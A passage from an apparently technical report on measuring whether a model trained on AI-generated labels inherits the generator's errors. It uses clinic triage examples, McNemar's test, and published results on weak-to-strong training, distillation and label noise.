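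The researchers then trained each model on both datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Most versions of T5 kept a positive score and most versions of OLMo kept a negative one, whichever dataset they were trained on. Across 32 biases, the models grouped more closely by starting model than by dataset. The habit appeared during training, but its direction depended mainly on the starting model. This may not carry over to the clinic, because the datasets taught general instruction-following, while the clinic's labels cover the task it tests. Still, the result is a good reason to train a second starting model on the generator's labels and check that training shifts it in the same direction.

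**The model trained on expert labels** shows what the same model could have learned. It agrees with the clinicians on 136 cases and the trained model agrees with them on 61, so it must get at least 75 cases right that the trained model gets wrong. Difficulty can therefore explain at most 34 of the trained model's 109 errors.

Both models must learn from the same messages, because the amount of data can decide which labels look better. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) works this out for a simple linear model with *d* inputs and *n* training examples. The expected error above the unavoidable minimum is

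σ²*d* / (*n* − *d* − 1) with real outcomes, and *B* + τ²*d* / (*n* − *d* − 1) with a teacher's labels,

where σ² is the random noise in the outcomes, τ² is the random noise in the teacher's labels, and *B* is the teacher's systematic error. More data shrinks the noise terms but leaves *B* untouched. Suppose *d* is 50, σ² is 1, τ² is 0.2 and *B* is 0.1:

| Training examples | Error with real outcomes | Error with the teacher's labels |
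|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The generator's labels are better than the clinicians' below about 450 examples and worse above that. With 2,000 generator labels and only 200 clinician labels, the generator's would do better (0.11 against 0.34, where lower is better), but with 2,000 of each, the clinicians' would do better (0.03 against 0.11).

Comparison with **the model trained on another generator's labels** helps separate the effect of this generator's labels from that of AI labels in general. The second generator should agree with the clinicians about as often as the first. Otherwise, a difference between the two trained models could just mean that one generator is more accurate.

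A generator from another company may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that one model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct link. The clinic should check how often the two generators label its own messages differently before it pays for the training run.

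**Repeated runs with new random seeds** show how much the siding rate changes by chance. Itzhak and colleagues found that some of their bias scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Suppose the clinic trains five models on each generator's labels:

| Labels (invented numbers) | Cases sided with the clinicians, by run |
|---|---|
| The clinic's generator | 61, 57, 66, 59, 63 |
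| Another generator | 92, 95, 86, 97, 91 |

Every run in the first row is below every run in the second. If the source of the labels made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten. With three runs of each, the chance would be 1 in 20, so three is the minimum.

### Testing the change with McNemar's test

The model sided with the clinicians on 102 cases before training and on 61 afterwards. Because the cases are the same both times, the clinic can see what happened to each one:

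| Invented numbers | After: clinicians' label | After: generator's label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: clinicians' label | 50 | 52 | 102 |
| Before: generator's label | 11 | 57 | 68 |
| Total | 61 | 109 | 170 |

Of the 109 errors that the trained model shares with the generator, 57 were there before training and 52 are new. Training also removed 11.

McNemar's test uses only the 63 cases on which the model's answer changed. If training had no tendency to push the model either way, each changed case would be as likely to move towards the generator as away from it, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test asks how often 63 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 52 to 11:

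*p* = 2 × [C(63, 0) + C(63, 1) + … + C(63, 11)] / 2⁶³ ≈ 0.00000017,

where C(63, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 63, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. This is about 1 in 6 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) checked several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, using 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's false alarm rate is allowed to reach 5%, but it never exceeded 3.7%, so the test misses some real changes. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided *p*. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

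The choice between the exact and mid-*p* tests makes no difference for the 170 cases, where mid-*p* is about 0.0000001, but it can for a small group. Suppose that, of the 15 cases where the patient's tone misled the generator, seven moved towards the generator and one moved away. The exact test gives *p* = 0.070, above the usual 0.05 cut-off, and the mid-*p* test gives 0.039, below it. The clinic should therefore choose a test before it sees the results.

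The expert-siding rate fell by 41 / 170, or 24 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval for paired data of about 16 to 33 points. Both the interval and the *p*-value assume that the cases are independent, and neither allows for differences between training runs. They show that this particular trained model differs from its starting point. The repeated seeds test whether another run would give a similar result.

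### The part that is specific to this generator

Training on labels from the clinic's generator lowered the model's score by 41 cases, from 102 to 61, while training on the other generator's labels lowered it by 10, from 102 to 92. The difference of 31 cases, or 18 percentage points, is the part of the shift specific to the clinic's generator, and it makes up about three-quarters of the 41-case drop.

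The other 10 cases could mean that training on any AI labels makes the model slightly worse, or that the two generators share some errors. To find out which, the clinic checks the second generator's labels on the 170 cases. These labels match the clinicians' on 110 cases and repeat the first generator's mistake on the other 60.

| Cases sided with the clinicians (invented numbers) | Only the clinic's generator is wrong (110) | Both generators are wrong (60) |
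|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 (64%) | 32 (53%) |
| Trained on the clinic's generator's labels | 38 (35%) | 23 (38%) |
| Trained on the other generator's labels | 75 (68%) | 17 (28%) |

The model trained on the second generator's labels does no worse than before on the cases that generator gets right. All of its losses are among the 60 cases that both generators get wrong, so the likely cause is their shared errors rather than AI labels in general. After training on the first generator's labels, the model also gets nine of those 60 cases wrong that it got right before. The clinic's model probably learned those nine errors from its labels too, even though another generator's labels would have led to the same errors.

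The left-hand column gives the cleanest evidence. Both trained models learned from AI labels on the same messages, yet they differ by 37 cases out of 110, and each tends to favour its own generator.

### The jet-tagging study

The same comparisons are possible on a large scale when the true answers are known. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) made them with particle physics data in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* A jet is a spray of particles recorded by a detector, and a jet tagger is a model that predicts whether a heavy particle called a top quark produced it. The researchers trained each of five small students with each of six teachers, which gave 30 pairs. They also trained each student on the true labels alone. Training for the distilled students put 70% of the weight on the teacher's probabilities and the rest on the true labels. They repeated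 every student's training with three seeds.

They then counted false positives, the ordinary jets that a model wrongly accepts as coming from a top quark, with every model set to accept half of the real top-quark jets. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The averages over the 30 pairs, calculated from the published counts, are:

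| False positives | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| On jets the teacher also got wrong | 276 | 302 |
| On jets the teacher got right | 224 | 94 |
| Total | 500 | 396 |

Students shared an average of 302 mistakes with their teacher when distilled and 276 without distillation. Distillation therefore added 26 on average, with a range from 6 to 67. Someone who saw only the distilled students might attribute all 302 to the teacher, though about nine in ten would have happened anyway. These students had no earlier training, so that can't explain the overlap. More likely, some jets are hard to classify, or the shared training data causes the same errors in students and teachers.

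The 30 results are not independent, because each teacher appears in five pairs and each student in six. But students also became more likely to repeat their own teacher's particular mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested students on ordinary jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if it had learned from the teacher that accepted it than if it had learned from the teacher that rejected it. Both versions of the student were distilled, so distillation in general can't explain the difference.

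Judging the labels by the teacher's mistakes alone would be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. Distillation added 26 false positives of one kind but removed 130 of the other, so the students improved overall. For the same reason, the clinic should also check whether training helped its model on the messages where the two labels agree.

The effect could be larger at the clinic, because the clinic's model trained only on generator labels. The jet students also trained on the true label for every example, which probably limited how much they copied their teachers. But the effect could also be smaller, because the jet students' teachers gave probabilities, which contain more information about a teacher's habits than a plain "urgent" or "not urgent" does.

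### When there are too few expert labels to train on

The model trained on expert labels is the comparison that needs the most expert labelling, because clinicians have to label a whole training set as well as the test set. If there aren't enough labels for both, the test set should come first. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) shows how testing without human labels can mislead. The study trained small models to predict where a person in a picture is looking. One set of training labels was deliberately useless, since it always gave the centre of the person's face. The model trained on it had an error of 0.174 when checked against labels of the same kind, which looked better than the 0.210 of a model trained on human labels, but its error against human labels was 0.303. The paper recommends measuring error on human-labelled data "however small the sample".

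*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), a study of knee scans, had expert labels for only 58 scans and used them for scoring. On those scans, the student's AUROC was 0.876 and the teacher's was 0.896. The paper warns that the student's score may be too high because of how the teacher's data was split. If a teacher trained on a test case, its labels can pass information about that case to the student, which is another reason to keep the test messages out of the generator's training data and prompt.

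Without a model trained on expert labels, the clinic can still compare the trained model with the same model before training and with a model trained on another generator's labels. These comparisons show whether the labels changed the model and how much of the change is specific to the generator. They can't show whether the model could have learned the clinicians' standard from better labels.

The clinic may be able to answer that with a small matched comparison. Suppose clinicians can label 500 training messages. The clinic trains one copy of the model on their labels and another on the generator's labels for the same messages. At a disagreement rate of 14%, the two training sets differ on only about 70 messages, so only a large difference in siding rates would be informative. Choosing messages on which several AI models disagree would raise that number, but both copies would then be trained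 on an unusual mix.

If even that is too expensive, the clinic can put a few clinician-labelled examples in the starting model's prompt. In the lottery experiment, Claude correctly predicted people's later choices 65% of the time with no information about them and 74% of the time after seeing 13 of their earlier choices. If examples in the prompt raise the expert-siding rate, the model can apply more of the clinicians' standard than it does by default. If they don't, training might still have worked, so the clinic learns little from that result.

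A mixed set of labels can't substitute for expert labels. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026) trained a comparison model on the labels that came with its 4,330 training items, but people had carefully labelled only 353 of them, or 8%. The paper says this mixture isn't equivalent to human annotation. If AI models wrote most of the other labels, the comparison model could share the errors it is supposed to reveal.

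### What different patterns of results mean

The percentages in this table are invented expert-siding rates on upheld cases. The first row is the clinic's result.

| Before training | This generator's labels | Another generator's labels | Expert labels | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 54% | 80% | The labels moved the model towards the generator, and most of the shift is specific to this generator |
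| 36% | 36% | 36% | 80% | The model already gave these answers, and AI labels left them in place |
| 60% | 75% | 74% | 80% | The model moved towards the experts, although the generator was wrong on all these cases |
| 60% | 36% | 37% | 38% | Training lowered the rate whoever wrote the labels, so the training procedure is the likely cause |
| 60% | 36% | 37% | 80% | Unsettled: the generators may share their errors, or AI labels in general may have this effect |
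| 36% | 36% | 36% | 37% | Unsettled: the cases may be too hard for the model, or the training too weak to change it |
| No usable answers | 36% | Not run | 80% | The source of the labels matters, but either set could be responsible for the gap |
| 60% | 25% to 62%, depending on the seed | 54% | 80% | Unsettled until the clinic trains more models |

In the third row, the student does better than its teacher, which is the result the weak-to-strong researchers hoped for. If the result matches the fifth row, the next step is the split by the second generator's labels. If it matches the sixth, the next step is more training or a larger model.

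Training can change a model's answers without changing its siding rate. If the model switched to the generator's side on 30 messages and away from it on 30 others, the rate would stay at 60% and McNemar's test would give *p* = 1, even though 60 of the 170 answers had changed. The model might have learned to ignore calm patients with serious symptoms while getting better at reading dates and doses. The clinic should therefore run the before-and-after comparison for each type of disagreement as well as for the whole set.

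## What trained models have been found to do

Trained models repeat some of their teacher's errors and avoid others, and the proportion they repeat depends on several conditions. Most experiments that measured this used a dataset's answer key rather than human experts, so the disagreement cases were the ones the teacher got wrong.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong experiments began with Burns and colleagues, who wanted to know what a strong model learns from a weaker one. Their models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the initial training of the largest took about ten million times as much computing as that of the smallest. Each experiment had four steps:

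1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with the right answers.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on the right answers, to see how well it could have done.

The student almost always ended up more accurate than its supervisor. To express by how much, Burns and colleagues calculated

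share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the model from step 4. A student at 70%, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, has recovered half the gap.

| Task | What stood in for the expert label | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with yes/no answers | The datasets' own answers | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
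| First move in a chess puzzle | The puzzle's solution | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better | Human labellers' preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Recovery was poorest on the one task that used people's preferences as the standard. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

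Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the supervisor's errors a student repeats, so researchers also measured how often the two gave the same answer. This agreement rate was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's wrong answers on at least 10% of cases.

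For the language datasets, Burns and colleagues then split the student's agreement with its supervisor by whether the supervisor was right or wrong. Because there are two possible answers, the student's agreement with the supervisor's wrong answers is the generator-siding rate, with the dataset's answers in place of expert labels. The results are plotted without exact figures, but larger students clearly repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to learn them. They suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit, at least with limited training data.

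This finding may provide little reassurance about clinical models. In these experiments the student was stronger than its supervisor, whereas developers who use AI labels usually train a small model on a large model's answers, as Johns Hopkins did with BERT and GPT-4. A small student has less knowledge of its own with which to correct its teacher's errors.

A strong student can lose knowledge it already had. The GPT-4 models' initial training included many chess games, and they could solve some puzzles without further training. After training on labels from very weak supervisors, some of the strong students solved fewer puzzles than they had before training on any labels.

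### Imitation grows during training

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was therefore learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern rather than memorising individual cases.

Stopping training at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language datasets than training to the end, and about 5 points more on the chatbot preferences. But finding that moment requires knowing the right answers. Burns and colleagues also tried stopping according to agreement with the supervisor's labels on held-out cases, which doesn't require them. On the language datasets, this recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the best moment. A developer who has only generator labels will tend to train for too long, because agreement with the generator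 can keep rising while agreement with the experts falls.

### A loss that rewards confident disagreement

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which also rewards the student for holding to its own answer. For a yes/no task it works as follows:

1. The student gives each case in a small batch a probability of "yes".
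2. A cut-off turns these probabilities into firm answers. It moves with each batch so that half the cases count as "yes", which matches datasets with equal numbers of each answer.
3. The training target for each case becomes a mixture, (1 − α) × the supervisor's probability + α × the student's firm answer, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.
4. The student's probability moves towards this target.
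5. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

In an illustration with invented numbers, the generator gives the calm message about the swollen calf a 0.1 probability of being "urgent", and the student gives it 0.7, which is above the cut-off. With α at zero, the target is 0.1, and training pushes the student towards the generator's error. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so training lowers the student's probability without changing its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.775, and training raises the student's probability for the right answer.

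The confidence loss raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's wrong answers. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on.

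The method made smaller students slightly worse, and it reinforces the student's existing predictions, including its mistakes. The cut-off also has to suit the task. If only 20% of messages are urgent, a rule that marks half of each batch as urgent would teach the student to mark too many. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions.

Training only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about is simpler but did less well. It helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

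### Errors that follow a rule

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can teach a student model different things. Burns and colleagues tested this by reversing some correct answers, always as many as a real supervisor got wrong. In one version they chose the answers at random, and in another they chose the answers to the longest questions. Students tended to keep improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned to reverse the answers to the longest questions.

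Another experiment made the supervisor's answer as easy to copy as possible by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. The student then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% for the original questions. With the confidence loss, it recovered 4.6% instead of about 80%. A clinic could create the same problem by accident if its records included a summary or an urgency flag from the generator, since the trained model could read the generator's assessment from the record.

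Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the harm done by random and consistent labelling errors on a task close to the clinic's. They trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as departments or levels of urgency. Another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, had written all 2,818 training messages and their labels, and the researchers replaced some of those labels with wrong ones. For random errors, the wrong label could be any other option, while for consistent errors it was always the option that versions of Laya trained without the added errors most often confused with the right one. For example, a question about logging in was labelled as a question about passwords.

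| Training labels replaced | Accuracy on 1,065 test messages | Change in percentage points | Answers that differ from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 9.5% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −0.2 | 8.1% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 | 10.9% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 | 17.7% |
| 20%, consistently | 79.4% | −7.4 | 13.9% |

At the same error rate, consistent errors reduced performance more than twice as much as random ones. In both cases four labels in five were still right, so with unlimited data a model that learned the most common label would make no mistakes. But real training data is limited, and consistent errors are more likely than random ones to outnumber the right labels in a small group of similar messages.

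Suppose five training messages are nearly alike, each has a 20% chance of a wrong label, and the model learns whichever label is most common among them. The model learns a wrong label 5.8% of the time if all the wrong labels are the same, but only 0.4% of the time if they are scattered across eleven options.

Each noisy result comes from a single training run. The consistent errors were also more plausible than the random ones, and Khan and Misri didn't test consistent but implausible errors, so either consistency or plausibility could explain the extra damage. They also chose the confusable options using the test messages, which may exaggerate the effect.

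The 9.5% in the first row is the average share of answers that differed between two runs on the same clean labels with different random seeds. The four clean runs had almost identical accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers to about 100 of the 1,065 messages. An evaluator who compared one clean model with one noisy model and attributed every changed answer to the labels would mostly be counting differences caused by chance. The run with 10% random errors changed fewer answers than a new seed did.

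The clinic has only two labels, so errors can't scatter across several wrong ones. Its generator's errors are consistent because they depend on a feature of the message, such as a calm tone. This pattern is closer to the rule about long questions, and the wrong label may even be more common than the right one among calm messages with grave symptoms.

Khan and Misri also had a second AI model label the test messages, and it disagreed with the original label on 37 of them. The clean versions of Laya disagreed with the original label on 39.9% of those messages, compared with 12.2% of the rest, so they still gave their generator's answer about 60% of the time when the second model disagreed with it. No person checked the 37 messages, so some may be hard to label rather than mislabelled.

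### The direction of comparison

In the experiments so far, the student learned from labels that the teacher had already written. In *on-policy distillation*, a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Whether the student picks up the teacher's errors depends on how training measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

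The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If the teacher gives option *v* the probability *T*(*v*) and the student gives it *S*(*v*), then

forward KL = Σ *T*(*v*) log[*T*(*v*) / *S*(*v*)] and reverse KL = Σ *S*(*v*) log[*S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*)].

Forward KL weights each option by how often the teacher chooses it, so it heavily penalises a student for neglecting something the teacher often does. Reverse KL uses the student's frequencies instead, so it mainly penalises the student for doing things the teacher wouldn't. Both reach zero only when the two models match exactly, but a student can approach that match very differently depending on which one it is trained to minimise.

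Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, planted an error in teachers to see which way of training students passed it on. The task was to list scores for eight items. They trained each teacher to end its list one item early about a fifth of the time, a mistake the students almost never made. Spotting the mistake needed no expert, since anyone can count the items. Each student trained on-policy for 42 steps of 128 prompts, and a comparison version trained for 71 steps on text the teacher had written.

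| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise in student's errors, forward KL | Rise, reverse KL | Rise, trained on the teacher's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 13.4 points | Under 0.05 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B from Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B from Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 19.7 | Under 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B from Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 | 23.2 |
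| Qwen3.5-4B from Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 | 22.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B from Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0 |

The last column is the most relevant to the clinic, because training on teacher-written labels is a form of forward KL. Students trained this way made the error at roughly the teacher's rate in all six pairs. Among the three Qwen3.5 students, the larger ones copied the error less under on-policy forward KL, but not when they were trained on the teacher's text.

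The difference comes from how strongly each objective pushes on a rare choice. Let *q* be the teacher's probability of making the error and *p* the student's. The push on the student's log-odds of making it is proportional to

*q* − *p* under forward KL, and *p*(1 − *p*)[logit *q* − logit *p*] under reverse KL,

where logit *x* is log[*x* / (1 − *x*)]. With a teacher at 20% and a student at 0.07%, these come to 0.199 and 0.004, so the push is nearly 50 times weaker under reverse KL. To check this explanation, Li and colleagues gave reverse KL the same strength as forward KL, but only at the point where the error occurs. The students then learned the error in both pairs of models tested. The formula correctly predicts which objective passes on the error, though not how fast.

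Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When training was extended from 42 to 210 steps, three of eight runs with the small Qwen3 student learned the error. Students that already made the error occasionally learned it within 42 steps, and for Qwen3 a starting rate of 0.11% was enough. A student can also learn an error when the teacher corrects a related one. One student often ran past the end of the list, and when the teacher corrected this, the student began to stop too early in 9% of its answers.

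Reverse KL is unlikely to protect the clinic, because with only two labels a model rarely gives the wrong one a probability near zero. If the student gives "not urgent" a probability of 30% and the generator gives it 90%, the gradients on the student's logit are nearly equal, at 0.60 for forward KL and 0.64 for reverse KL.

The way an evaluator runs the student can also hide what it has learned. When Li and colleagues always took the Qwen3 student's most likely output, its lists were nearly perfect, because an error with a probability of 20% is never the most likely choice. The error appeared only when they sampled outputs according to their probabilities. For a classifier, the equivalent precaution is to check the probabilities as well as the labels.

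### A teacher with better information

*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports all three rates that a disagreement test needs. Its models answer questions about recordings. During training, the student heard recordings with varying amounts of added noise, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, heard clean versions. The method moved the student's word choices towards the teacher's and rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for agreeing with the teacher only when the student's answer was correct. In the main test, the noise was ten times as powerful as the original sound.

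Based on the published percentages, the teacher was still wrong in about 1,430 of 3,596 cases. The benchmark's answers served in place of expert labels.

| When the teacher was wrong | Gave the teacher's answer | Gave the correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.87% | 39.80% | 26.33% |
| Trained on correct answers, without a teacher | 31.08% | 43.44% | 25.48% |
| Baseline with the same teacher | 32.68% | 43.30% | 24.02% |
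| EchoDistill | 34.15% | 42.11% | 23.74% |

The last row alone overstates how many of its teacher's errors the student copied. The student gave a third of the teacher's wrong answers after training, but the first row shows that it gave nearly as many before. That number rose by about four, while the number of correct answers rose by about 33. A student and teacher that start as the same model will share many mistakes from the outset.

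When the teacher was right, the student's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.8% on the questions where the teacher was confident, and from 67.2% to 71.0% on the others. So the student learned from its teacher's right answers without copying noticeably more of the wrong ones. Including the correct answers in the reward probably helped, and a clinic that has only generator labels couldn't do that. When the teacher was wrong, the baseline gave the correct answer slightly more often than EchoDistill did.

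### Answer keys in place of experts

None of these four studies asked a doctor, lawyer or scientist for the right answer. Wang's scheduling study used a professional, and the student gave that professional's answer in an estimated 41% of the disagreement cases. The jet-tagging study had true answers from physics, which is a firmer standard than expert opinion but a different one.

The substitution matters because answer keys contain errors, and the blind review by Nahum and colleagues found that these are concentrated in the disagreement set. If the datasets used by Burns and colleagues have similar faults, some of the apparent errors their students copied were correct answers. Answer keys also have no contested cases, so these experiments can't show what a student does when experts disagree with each other.

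### What the clinic can change

The kind of error matters most, and the clinic can influence it before training. If its generator overlooks recent surgery, correcting the prompt and relabelling the affected messages would remove that pattern from the labels.

The clinic can also try a larger student and save several versions during training. It should choose among them using clinician labels kept out of the final test, since selecting by the generator's labels would favour a version that had trained for too long. A confidence loss is worth trying if the model was mostly right before training. The clinic's model matched the clinicians' labels on 60% of the upheld cases before training, so it is a doubtful candidate.

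A small share of expert labels helps only if the clinic puts them in the right place. Suppose 400 of its 20,000 training messages are calm accounts of grave symptoms, and the generator labels one in five of them correctly. (These numbers are invented.) If clinicians relabel a share *f* of these messages, the share with the right label becomes

*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*),

which passes one half when *f* is above 37.5%. Relabelling 5% of all messages at random would raise it only to 24%, and the model would probably still learn the wrong answer. To reach 37.5% by random selection, clinicians would have to relabel 7,500 messages. If the clinic can pick out the calm messages with grave symptoms, it needs only about 150.

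When the clinic can't identify the group, it can use a random sample of messages with both labels to correct the training loss:

corrected loss = average loss on all generator labels + average of (loss on the expert label − loss on the generator label) over the sample.

The second term estimates how far the generator's labels distort the loss. On average, the corrected loss equals what the clinic would have got if clinicians had labelled everything. Survey statisticians call this idea a difference estimator. But the correction is noisy when the sample is small, and it can fail badly with a large model. Where the two labels differ, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the generator label approaches zero, so the model can lower the loss by memorising the sampled messages without learning anything general.

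One way to limit memorisation is to leave most of the model fixed. Burns and colleagues trained student models on weak labels, froze them, and then trained a linear classifier on their activations using the correct answers. The classifier reached an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on models without the weak-label training and 82% for models trained fully on the correct answers. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct distinction easier to extract, much as probes could recover the truth from the quirky models. A linear classifier has few parameters, so it should need fewer expert labels than training the whole model, although the experiment didn't test how few.

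The expert labels should include hard cases. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to only easy chess puzzles, the models improved on the test overall, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.
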